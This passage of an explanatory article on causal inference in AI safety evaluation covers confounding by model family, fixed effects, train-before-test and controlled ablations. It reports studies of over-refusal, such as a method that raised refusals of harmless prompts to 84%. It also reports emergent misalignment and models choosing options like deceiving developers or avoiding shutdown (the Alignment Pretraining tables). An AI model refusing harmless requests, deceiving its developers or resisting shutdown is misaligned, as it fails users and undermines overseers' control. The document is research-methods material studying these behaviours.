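| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 3.3% |
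| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 3.4% |

The small Llama models refused more than the Qwen models on both benchmarks, and the Qwen models' refusal rates were within a few points of one another. However, Llama-3.3-70B refused less often than any of the Qwen models on ToxiGen. The formal test, which compared a few generations of each family on ToxiGen, found no significant difference in over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14). The models therefore cluster somewhat by family, but less than the headline suggests.

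Clustering by family wouldn't identify the cause in any case. Models in one family tend to share sources of pretraining data, much of their recipe and the people who make the decisions, so we would expect them to be very similar whichever of these matters most. The DeepSeek and Qwen pair supports the case for post-training better than the family averages do.

Because models cluster in families, three or four models from one family give a regression less information than the same number of unrelated models. If a company uses a method in all its models, the estimated effect of the method will also include the effects of whatever else those models share. Researchers can partly deal with this by using fixed effects to compare models only within families.

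The relation between size and safety may change even within one model family. Keough found that in Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with averages of 1.94 and 1.71 over all the system-prompt conditions. In Gemini 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53. A regression with a single coefficient for capability, like b in the earlier equation, assumes the same relation for all models, so fitting it to these four averages would give the wrong relation for both generations.

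The reversal is small and depends on the prompts. On requests for praise of the user's intellect or abilities, with no added instructions, the two Pro versions in generation 3.0 still scored 3.19 and 3.29, well above Flash at 2.64. One of those Pro versions was also the study's main judge, although a judge from another company agreed with its refuse-or-comply verdicts 93% of the time on a sample. Keough mentions a change in Google's preference training as a possible cause of the reversal but can't confirm that there was one, and says the design doesn't identify the mechanism.

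### Crediting the developer

Other studies are less careful about causes. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as general chatbots, financial specialists and medical specialists. Another model played users with 32 personalities and tried to draw out sexual content, misinformation or violence over several turns. Meta's Llama-2 models were the safest across 6,300 conversations. In conversations of up to seven turns, 3.5% of those with Llama-2 models contained a harmful answer, compared with 9.5% for the Mistral family and 11.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3 family. *SAGE* says the differences "can be attributed to" how far each developer prioritises safety and which interventions it chooses.

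The data support the ranking, at least for these prompts and this grading method, but not the explanation that it reflects the developer's priorities. That explanation may be right, but the experiment could not have shown it to be wrong, because it included no version of Llama 2 without Meta's safety work. The model families also differ in pretraining data and in every part of post-training, and "the developer's priorities" is nearly a label for all these confounders together.

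Jindal and colleagues report that the Llama-2 models refused to engage in 59% of the seven-turn conversations, against about 16% for Mistral, which may help explain Llama 2's low harmful rate. If no conversation counted as both refused and harmful, the harmful share of the remaining conversations was roughly 8.5% for Llama 2 and 11% for Mistral, so most of the 6-point gap disappears. Refusal is often the right response to a user seeking something harmful, so these refusals don't invalidate the low rate. But the rate could reflect a general readiness to refuse as much as any skill at recognising danger.

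*S-EVAL* had also credited the same family with better safety a year earlier. On 1,000 risky prompts in English, Llama-2-13B-Chat gave safe answers 85.1% of the time, Qwen-14B-Chat 73.5% and Vicuna-13B 57.1%, although the Qwen models were more capable at similar sizes. Yuan, Chen and colleagues took this to suggest that "the architecture or alignment methods" of Llama 2 promoted safety better.

Architecture probably doesn't explain the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2. Alignment methods are a more plausible explanation, but Llama 2 was also pretrained on new data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

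In the study, safety also varied between generations of the same model family. Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat gave safe answers 77.2% of the time, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct did so only 54.7% of the time. Yuan, Chen and colleagues link this drop to a lower rate of refusing harmful prompts. Someone who had concluded from the Llama-2 scores that Meta's approach to alignment was the safest would have wrongly expected the next generation to do at least as well.

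## Can statistical adjustment remove the bias?

Researchers who can't retrain other companies' models can still improve on a plain regression. The most common method is to compare only models that share an origin, so that whatever they have in common cancels out.

### Comparing models built on the same base

Companies and hobbyists have published thousands of models fine-tuned from a small number of open base models. A researcher can therefore ask whether, among the models built on one base, those with more safety training score better. A regression can do this for many bases at once by giving each base its own starting level, called a fixed effect:

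S_ij = a_j + tT_ij + u_ij

Here i is a model built on base j, and a_j is that base's starting level, which replaces the single a of the earlier equation. This equation omits capability for simplicity. Estimating it gives the same t as subtracting the base's average score from each model's score and the base's average treatment from each model's treatment, then fitting one line to the differences.

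An invented example with six models shows how much this can matter. Different teams fine-tuned these models from two base models, P and Q, and T is now the number of safety examples used for each model, in thousands.

| Base | Safety examples (thousands) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 88 |
| P | 2 | 90 |
| P | 3 | 92 |
| Q | 5 | 76 |
| Q | 6 | 78 |
| Q | 7 | 80 |

On either base, each extra thousand safety examples goes with a gain of 2 points, but a line through all six models has a slope of −2.3 points per thousand. The pooled line slopes downward because Q is the less safe base and the teams that used it added more safety examples, perhaps to make up for that. Subtracting each base's averages leaves the same three pairs for P and Q, (−1, −2), (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the slope through these is +2.

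Fixed effects remove anything that adds the same amount to the score of every model built on the same base. That can include data filtering, architecture and random variation in the pretraining run. The researcher doesn't need a record of any of these, which is a big advantage over adding control variables one at a time.

The drawback is that many models no longer contribute to the estimate. If every model on a base received the same treatment, the subtraction leaves only zeros for T. In the running example, the old and new releases come from different base models, so the pair would contribute nothing to a regression with base fixed effects. Using a fixed effect for each family, such as all Qwen models, keeps more models in the comparison but removes less of the bias, because generations of a family often differ in their pretraining data.

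### The base model as a common cause

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) built their analysis in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* around the base model. They studied capabilities rather than safety, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They could trace 3,360 of its 4,576 models to a known base, largely from the models' names and parameter counts. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but the model listed there is often itself fine-tuned from another.

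The team ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common bases. The main components were nearly the same for five of them, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but clearly different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A capability score that uses one set of weights for every model, like the one in *Safetywashing*, may therefore mean something different for models built on Mistral-7B. The team also hid some of the scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and generally predicted them more accurately with data from that base alone than with the whole leaderboard.

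Jin and colleagues then looked for causal links between capabilities in a dataset of more than 1,500 models. They treated the base model as a common cause of all the capabilities, and fine-tuning as an intervention on them. Within each base, they used independent component analysis, which splits correlated scores into statistically independent sources. They then searched for an ordering of three hidden capabilities that fit several bases at once, letting the strength of the links differ between bases. The best-fitting order, for models built on four bases, was general reasoning, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics.

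This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the links are linear and that the benchmarks reflect the hidden capabilities in the same way on every base model. The result also depends on which base models are included. When the team added two more, the first capability no longer looked like general reasoning, although the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

Jin and colleagues also tested that link by experiment, fine-tuning several base models on prompts from an instruction-following benchmark. Accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B, and fell from 13% to 12% for Gemma-2-9B. The same training seems to have different effects on different bases, and a fixed-effects regression with a single t would average over them. They suggest estimating the effect separately for each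 base, and want evaluations of fine-tuning methods to name the exact base models they apply to.

### Models that let families differ

Fixed effects discard everything that differences between families might reveal. Latent-variable models keep some of it by inferring quantities that nobody observes directly. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each family a hidden variable of its own:

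θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i

In this equation, θ_i represents the hidden skills of model i, and x_i represents its size and amount of training data. β is the effect of size and data, which is the same in every family, and α_l is how well family l turns size and data into skill. The values of α come from a single normal distribution with a mean of zero, so data from all the other families helps give a sensible estimate even for a family with two or three models.

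A researcher studying safety could add the treatment T to x. But the distribution of α doesn't depend on x, so the model would assume that families using the method are otherwise no safer or less safe than the rest, which is the very point in doubt. If the scores in the six-model example were noisier, a model of this kind would give a slope somewhere between −2.3 and +2. Fixed effects don't need the assumption about families, so they are the better choice for estimating a method's effect. Cai and colleagues designed their model partly to predict the scores of untested models, and the assumption matters less for that purpose.

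The capability score in these regressions also has problems. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main factor extracted by earlier methods largely reflects model size, and that methods based on scaling laws ignore measurement error. In Kearns's alternative, model size influences capabilities, which influence benchmark scores with some error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did.

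Controlling for a noisy capability score removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example, adjusting for a 2-unit difference in capability cut the estimate from 6 points to 2. If noise in the score shrinks its estimated slope from 2 to 1.2, the adjustment removes only 2.4 points and leaves an estimate of 3.6.

### Training every model before the test

Researchers who have the models' weights can go further and change the models themselves, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, for instance by adding exam-style questions to the pretraining data. It doesn't involve leaked test answers, and the team considers it acceptable or at least unavoidable. But developers do it to different degrees and rarely publish enough detail for anyone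 to measure it, so it confounds comparisons between models.

The team tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They regressed benchmark scores on pretraining compute and on whether a model was newer than November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. When they reran the regression, the newer models no longer had a significant lead on either test, mainly because the older models had improved so much.

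The evidence that the gap closed is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. In the team's causal analysis, the remaining difference was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9. On GSM8K it was 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 6 points in either direction.

The most convincing part of the study is a check in which the team knew the right answer. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data, which gave the copies a lead over the originals much like that of the newer models. When they then trained both the copies and the originals on the task data, the lead vanished. In a separate test, newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks in their usual format, but had a large one when the team rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple-choice items. This suggests that newer models had become better at the format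 and had not simply memorised the answers.

The method requires enough training that prior exposure to the task no longer gives any model an advantage, and training data that suit the test. The adjustment closed only 19% of the gap on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. MMLU Pro questions have ten answer choices, whereas most of the training questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four choices, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

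Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning because they worried that the choice of data could drive the results. When they fine-tuned one model, its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which reasoning dataset the 1,000 training examples came from. Their method first trains the model on a single question and its answer to teach it the format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding each response that agrees with the majority of the model's attempts. Accuracy varied by less than 1 point depending on which question was used in the first step.

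Wang and Heckel gave this extra training to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to reasoning models that others had built from it. In previously published scores, the fine-tuned models led their base by 27 points on average. After the extra training the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek's distilled model stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may come from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but the gap may also have closed because the adjustment gave the base model the kind of training whose effect was being measured. Developers had made several of the fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the adjustment also uses reinforcement learning on maths problems.

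### Would this work for safety?

The same problem is worse for safety. Suppose models trained with a new method score 90 and the others score 85. A researcher then gives every model the same large amount of safety training, and they all reach 95. The estimated effect is zero, even if the method caused the entire 5-point difference between the released models. The experiment measures whether the method adds anything once a model has had plenty of other safety training, which may be useful to know but is a different estimand from the method's effect on the released models.

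*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) draws a similar distinction between direct testing, which measures how a model performs when deployed, and testing after identical fine-tuning, which measures what it can achieve once adapted. The argument for fine-tuning first is that direct tests rank models inconsistently. Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average rank agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement, so two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order only about three quarters of the time. Direct testing is still useful to someone choosing an assistant, who needs to know how safe it is as sold.

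A better option for safety would be to use harmless tasks to train every model in only the skills the test requires. Before running AgentHarm, for example, a researcher could teach every model to use the necessary tools, so that none would score as safe merely because it couldn't use them.

Even harmless training could overwrite the safety training under study. Jin and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for one skill can make it lose others. A model might lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests in the same way. Treated models may also lose more than untreated ones. If the extra training lowers the treated models' safety scores from 90 to 84 and the untreated models' scores from 85 to 83, the estimated effect falls from 5 points to 1. The researcher then can't tell whether the extra training removed a confounder or erased part of the treatment. A second safety test that doesn't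 need the new skill would help, because a drop in its scores would suggest that the treatment was partly erased.

Reinforcement learning by majority vote looks even less suitable. It rewards a model for giving its most common answer, which is often correct on a maths problem. But if a model usually complies with a harmful request, a majority vote would reward it for complying, and the adjustment could make the model less safe.

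### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis doesn't remove any bias. It takes the estimate as given and asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain it away. Suppose a regression credits a method with 5 points. If the method actually did nothing, the omitted-variable formula shows how large an effect a single hidden factor would need:

| Treated models with the factor | Untreated models with the factor | Effect needed to explain 5 points |
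|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 25 points |
| 75% | 25% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10% | 6.25 points |

The researcher has to judge whether such a factor is plausible. Friedrich and colleagues found gaps of up to 10 points between base models of similar size, so a hidden difference in pretraining could well be large enough to produce the bias in the middle row. An estimate of 5 points from a pooled regression is therefore fragile. An estimate of 20 points would be much harder to dismiss. At the same shares, the factor would need an effect of 40 points, and the base models in that study differed by almost 30 points at most. Several weaker factors could still add up to the same bias.

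A measured variable can also help researchers judge how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for the whole estimate. In the capability example, a hidden factor that removed half as many points as capability did would bring the estimate to zero, and few researchers could rule that out. Because of sampling error, even a smaller bias can matter. If the confidence interval around a 5-point estimate runs from 2 to 8, a bias of only 2 points is enough for the interval to include zero.

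Other robustness checks are easy to confuse with this one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved their cutoff date from November 2023 to September 2023 and to January 2024, and their findings held, so the result doesn't depend on the exact date. But a hidden confounder could bias all three versions of the analysis in the same way.

### Who chooses the recipe?

Fixed effects for each base model rule out pretraining differences as a hidden cause of a gap between two models on the same base. Differences in post-training can still explain the gap, and developers don't choose their post-training methods at random.

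Jin and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated the average effect of fine-tuning, adjusting for pretraining compute. Their estimates were gains of 13.9 points on instruction following and 3.7 on hard maths, and a loss of 4.4 on MMLU Pro. They warn that these figures are causal only if different base models received the same mix of fine-tuning, a condition they consider difficult to defend in practice. It would fail if, for example, researchers preferred Qwen models for maths projects because those models gained more from maths training.

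Fixed effects would remove a general difference in scores between Qwen and Llama models, but teams working with the same base also differ in how careful they are. Jin and colleagues found that some leaderboard models performed worse than their base models. Teams that use a safety method are probably less likely to publish such a model, so the regression would attribute the effect of their care to the method.

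In the six-model example, suppose that each extra thousand safety examples came with stricter preference training worth 1.5 points. The table would look the same and the slope within each base would still be 2, but the examples would have added only 0.5 points per thousand. Subtracting the base averages can't separate the two effects, because both treatments vary among models on the same base. To find the effect of the examples alone, researchers would have to train copies of one base with different numbers of safety examples and the same preference training.

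## How is a comparison on one fixed base model built?

Training copies of one base model is simpler in principle than interpreting a regression. The hard parts are deciding what the untreated copies get in place of the safety method and giving every copy the same amount of training.

### The procedure

In the running example, the developer wants to know how much of the 5-point drop in harmful answers to credit to its new method. It could run this experiment:

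1. Save the new base model as a checkpoint (a file with all its parameters) and start every arm from that file.
2. Define the arms. The treated arm gets the complete new post-training recipe. The control arm gets the same recipe with the old safety method in place of the new one.
3. Choose a unit for the amount of training and give both arms the same amount.
4. Train each arm several times with different seeds, since two runs of the same arm differ by chance.
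5. Test all the finished models with the same prompts, settings and graders.
6. Report general capability and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) beside the harmful-response rate.

If the control arm gives harmful answers 13% of the time and the treated arm 10%, the method accounts for about 3 points of the 5-point drop between the releases. The other 2 come from everything else that changed. The 13% is an estimate of the missing rate, Y_new(0).

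The last step matters because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing nearly everything. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested DirectRefusal, which trains reasoning models to refuse harmful requests without thinking them through. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, it cut harmful answers on the StrongReject benchmark from 66% to 12% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 84%.

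### What should the control arm get?

The base model with no further training is a poor control. It hasn't been trained to answer questions, so almost any fine-tuning would change how often it gives harmful answers. Comparing against it therefore mixes the effect of the safety method with the effect of turning the model into an assistant.

Starting from a finished assistant doesn't fully solve this, because further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on school maths problems. For models with ordinary pretraining, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complied with) nearly quadrupled. If a developer trained an assistant on a mixture of maths and new safety data and compared it with the original assistant, the damage from the maths would make the safety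 data look less effective. A better control is the same assistant trained on the same maths, with harmless conversations in place of the safety data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use a particularly careful control in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned eight open models, all of them already assistants, on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Bad medical advice, for instance, would be paired with sound advice on the same questions. The treatment here is harmful, but the same design would work for a safety method.

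Both arms also used the same training settings and seed. Any difference between the arms must therefore come from the answers, through their length as well as their content, and not from the topic, the prompt format or fine-tuning itself.

Domingues and colleagues measured how far each model's behaviour moved from its starting point:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Averaged over datasets and eight kinds of behaviour, the shift from harmful data ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, while the control models' rates barely changed.

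These main shifts compare each model with itself before fine-tuning. That would normally be a weak comparison, but it is justified here because the control models barely shifted. If the controls had shifted by 0.2, a shift of 0.3 in a treated model would have been much weaker evidence that the treatment had an effect. The control models were also fine-tuned and given the same test prompts, so their near-zero shifts show that the prompts are not provocative enough to draw bad answers from every fine-tuned model.

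The benchmark's other safeguards would also suit a test of a safety method. Domingues and colleagues removed test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, used two judge models from different families, and tracked capability, coherence and refusals. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of capability, so they warn that part of its large shift may reflect incompetence.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B is also hard to interpret. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Because of the model's unusual architecture, these matrices reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model may resist bad data, or the training may have barely changed it. An ablation of a safety method that finds no effect is ambiguous in the same way unless the researchers check that the training changed the model.

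Using harmless filler data in the control arm shows what the safety data adds to ordinary training. OpenAI's controlled pair instead uses the older safety method as the control, which tests whether the new method improves on current practice.

### What counts as the same amount of training?

Researchers can match arms in several units:

- **Examples** are pairs of a prompt and an answer. This unit suits a team that is short of good prompts, perhaps because experts have to write them.
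- **Tokens** are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. Long answers contain more of them.
- **Optimizer steps** are updates to the model's parameters. Each step uses a batch of examples, so 1,000 examples in batches of 8 make 125 steps.
- **Arithmetic operations** measure computing work. A common approximation for full training is 6 × parameters × tokens.

These units can give different results. In a hypothetical experiment, a control arm trained on harmless conversations gives harmful answers 20% of the time. One safety method trains the model on refusals of about 200 tokens each. Another trains it on refusals of about 1,000 tokens each, which begin with reasoning about the request.

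| Arm | Examples | Tokens | Steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 1,000 | 200,000 | 125 | 12% |
| Reasoned refusals | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 125 | 9% |
| Short refusals, larger set | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 625 | 7% |

Reasoned refusals do better by 3 points when the numbers of examples are equal, but short refusals do better by 2 when the numbers of tokens, and so roughly the amounts of computing work, are equal. Both results are correct, so a team with only 1,000 suitable prompts should use reasoned refusals, while a team with plenty of prompts and little computing power should use short ones. A paper that published only the top two rows and called the comparison matched would mislead the team with little computing power.

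Matching on tokens also means that the number of training steps no longer matches. The developer could equalize the steps by using batches of 40 for the larger set, but then the batch sizes would differ. The developer could instead keep the 1,000 short refusals and add 800,000 tokens of harmless conversation. The number of refusals and the total tokens would then both match, and the comparison would show whether the reasoning in the long refusals improves safety more than the same amount of ordinary text. No two arms can match in every respect, so a study needs to state which unit it matched on. Its result is more reassuring if the same method also wins when the arms are matched on a different unit.

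Compute used before training counts as well. Generating text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, a third of the compute needed to train on the same text once. If a model writes five candidate answers for each one it keeps, generation takes 10 units of compute for every 6 used in training. If a teacher ten times the size writes one answer per prompt, generation takes 20. A method that needs little compute for training can therefore need the most overall.

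An unequal search for good settings, such as the learning rate, is easier to overlook. A team may try ten settings for its own method and run the older method once with settings from someone else's paper. The team's method then gets more computing power and ten chances to be lucky. If runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point and the settings make no real difference, the best of ten will look about 1.5 points better than an average run. Giving each arm the same number of attempts fixes the imbalance. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes most of the bias from luck on the test prompts.

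### ThinkSafe and its rerun against SafePath

*THINKSAFE* shows how much matching can change a published gap. Training a model to reason can weaken its safety, and Lee and colleagues wanted to restore that safety without using a larger teacher model. Their method adds a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a safety classifier discards anything unsafe. The model then trains on the remaining answers without the added instruction, along with its own answers to harmless prompts.

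The team compared ThinkSafe with five other methods on copies of the same models. The other methods kept the settings from their original papers, so the amount of data varied from 400 examples for SafePath to 40,000 for SafeChain. SafePath trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with the phrase "Let's think about safety first". On Qwen3-8B, the average harm rate was 19.57% for the starting model, 20.65% for SafePath and 4.50% for ThinkSafe, so SafePath did not appear to make this model safer.

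Lee and colleagues then retrained SafePath on the same prompts as ThinkSafe, which lowered SafePath's average harm rate to 11.50%. ThinkSafe's rate was still lower, but the gap shrank from about 16 percentage points to 7.

The name "average harm rate" is slightly misleading because the measure averages three harmful-response rates with the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Without the refusal rate, the average is 14.7% for the retrained SafePath and 5.6% for ThinkSafe, so the conclusion doesn't depend on including it.

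The arms are also not fully matched, because they use the same prompts but very different numbers of training tokens. SafePath trains the model on one short phrase per harmful prompt, while ThinkSafe trains it on a whole chain of reasoning and an answer. Lee and colleagues take the result as confirmation that refusals written by the model itself are a better basis for safety. The rerun supports ThinkSafe as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of who wrote the refusals from the effect of their length.

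Another experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on how much it matters which model writes the refusals. ThinkSafe lowered the average harm rate of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model by 8 points. When the team instead trained that model on refusals that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with the same added instruction, the rate fell by 14.3 points. But training on another model's text consistently hurt reasoning. Self-written refusals may be more useful for preserving a model's reasoning than for making it safer.

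Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own filtered answers without the added instruction. This is close to an ideal control, and its rate of 21.3% was no better than the starting model's. But the filter was stricter than ThinkSafe's because it kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. The control was therefore trained mostly on prompts that the model already handled well, which may explain part of the difference.

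The paper does count the time spent generating data when it compares ThinkSafe with online methods, in which the model keeps producing new answers during training. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours, including 0.45 hours of data generation, and reached an average harm rate of 29.65%. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO took 21.3 hours and reached 37.0%. GRPO did worse despite running seven times as long, so a shortage of computing time can't explain its higher harm rate. An online form of self-distillation did slightly better than ThinkSafe, at 28.9%, but took 37.2 hours, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two would do better with equal time.

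### When the intervention is in pretraining

Methods that change the pretraining data can't start from a shared checkpoint, because they produce different base models. Researchers instead hold the pretraining setup fixed. Every arm has the same architecture, size, training settings and number of tokens, and the same collection of text before the intervention alters it. All arms then go through the same post-training and tests. In the definition of a causal effect, the unit b is this setup rather than one finished base model. Because each arm is a separate pretraining run, the measured difference between arms includes chance variation between runs as well as the effect of the intervention.

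O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this design to test whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One arm used unfiltered data. Another used a strong filter that removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A third used the same filter for most of pretraining and a weaker one in the final stage, which used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents.

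Filtering removes text, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered arms on slightly more than one full pass of the remaining data to match the other arms' total tokens. The filtered arms still saw less distinct text. The team calculated that running the classifier took 0.83% as much compute as training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the targeted biology, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. A blocklist also removes harmless documents, and the design does not control for this. Training another model with a random 8% of documents replaced would show whether replacing that much text has any effect of its own.

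In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. One arm used ordinary web data, and another used data with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more arms used the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved badly in one arm and well in the other. All four arms then had the same post-training.

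Each test scenario had two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. These are the shares of misaligned choices on the questions for which the team had written synthetic documents. The post-trained models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 33.5% |
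| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 9.3% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to questions the team had kept out of document generation. On those questions, the base model's rate was 5.9%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary data. The two arms with added documents trained on about 1% more tokens than the others, but this can't explain the result, because the rate rose in one arm and fell steeply in the other.

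The arm trained on documents about badly behaved AI had the worst base model but the second-best finished assistant, so a researcher who tested only the base models would have ranked the finished assistants wrongly. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

The team did only one training run per arm because of the cost. Its error bars cover variation from prompt wording but not variation between training runs. A 35-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point difference between ordinary data and added bad behaviour could be. On the held-back questions, those two base models scored almost the same.

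Intervening late in pretraining lets the compared models start from a shared checkpoint again, and it takes far less compute. Tice and colleagues also took models that had finished pretraining and trained them on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. They did this with two sets of documents, and the resulting models are better controls for each other than models without the extra stage, because they start from the same base model and get the same amount of training. The base model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 0.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

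*Safety Pretraining* has a strong control. Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary or safety-focused data, then gave both kinds safety training. The comparison therefore shows what safer pretraining adds to normal practice. The difference between the models depended on when they were tested. Before post-training, the attack success rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After safety training, both rates were near zero. Fine-tuning on maths problems then raised them to 38.8% for the ordinary model and about 8% for the best safety-pretrained version.

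That best version used a special marker for unsafe passages in the pretraining data. The team also included some marked examples in its post-training data to keep the model interpreting the marker correctly, so post-training was not quite identical across the arms. In a separate comparison, a model given the marker only during fine-tuning was at about 30%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from pretraining.

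### How much of the method?

An experiment with one treated arm tests a method with only one amount of training data. SafePath looked useless with 400 examples and fairly effective with ThinkSafe's far larger set of prompts. If Lee and colleagues had tested only the 400 examples, readers might have concluded that the idea was bad, when the problem was at least partly too little data.

A dose-response design trains several arms with increasing amounts of the intervention and keeps everything else the same. For a safety dataset, the arms might have 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples, with harmless data added so that every arm trains on the same number of tokens. If safety improves steadily with the dose, chance is a less plausible explanation than it would be for a single good result. A developer can also use the curve to see when adding more data stops being worthwhile.

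Maini and colleagues inserted their marker at 3%, 5% or 10% of the positions in unsafe passages, and the attack success rate was lowest at 5%. Because they tested only three percentages, this could be a real optimum or ordinary variation between runs. They also chose 5% using the same measure they used to compare the methods, so its result may be slightly too favorable.

An experiment that varies the dose can easily vary something else too. Tice and colleagues compared adding about 5.5 billion tokens of text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining with adding 0.5 billion near the end. The smaller, later dose gave a slightly better base model (6.0% misaligned choices against 9.2%) but a worse assistant after post-training (13.8% against 9.3%, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless). Because the arms differ in both amount and timing, the team would need another arm, with 0.5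 billion tokens spread throughout pretraining, to separate the two effects.

### Adding a component or removing it

When a recipe contains several safety components that may overlap, a factorial design can measure how they interact by training an arm for every combination. Tice and colleagues had enough arms to do this for filtering and for the documents about well-behaved AI. These are the base models' rates of misaligned choices:

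| | Ordinary data | AI discussion filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| No added documents | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 4.2% |

Filtering lowers the rate by 13.8 points on its own, but by only 5.0 points when added to the documents. The documents lower it by 35.5 points on their own and by 26.7 points when added to filtering. Adding the two separate effects would give a reduction of 49.3 points, which is impossible because the rate starts at 44.7%.

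A developer who starts with nothing and adds filtering would therefore report an effect almost three times as large as one who starts with both components and removes filtering. Both estimates are valid, because the first measures the effect of filtering without the documents and the second measures it with them. For a developer who already uses the documents, the effect of filtering is 5.0 points.

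Whether filtering appears to work better with the documents also depends on the scale used. Filtering removes 31% of the misaligned choices on its own and 54% when the documents are present, but its effect in percentage points is smaller with the documents. A claim that two methods "work better together" therefore can't be interpreted unless the report also gives the scale.

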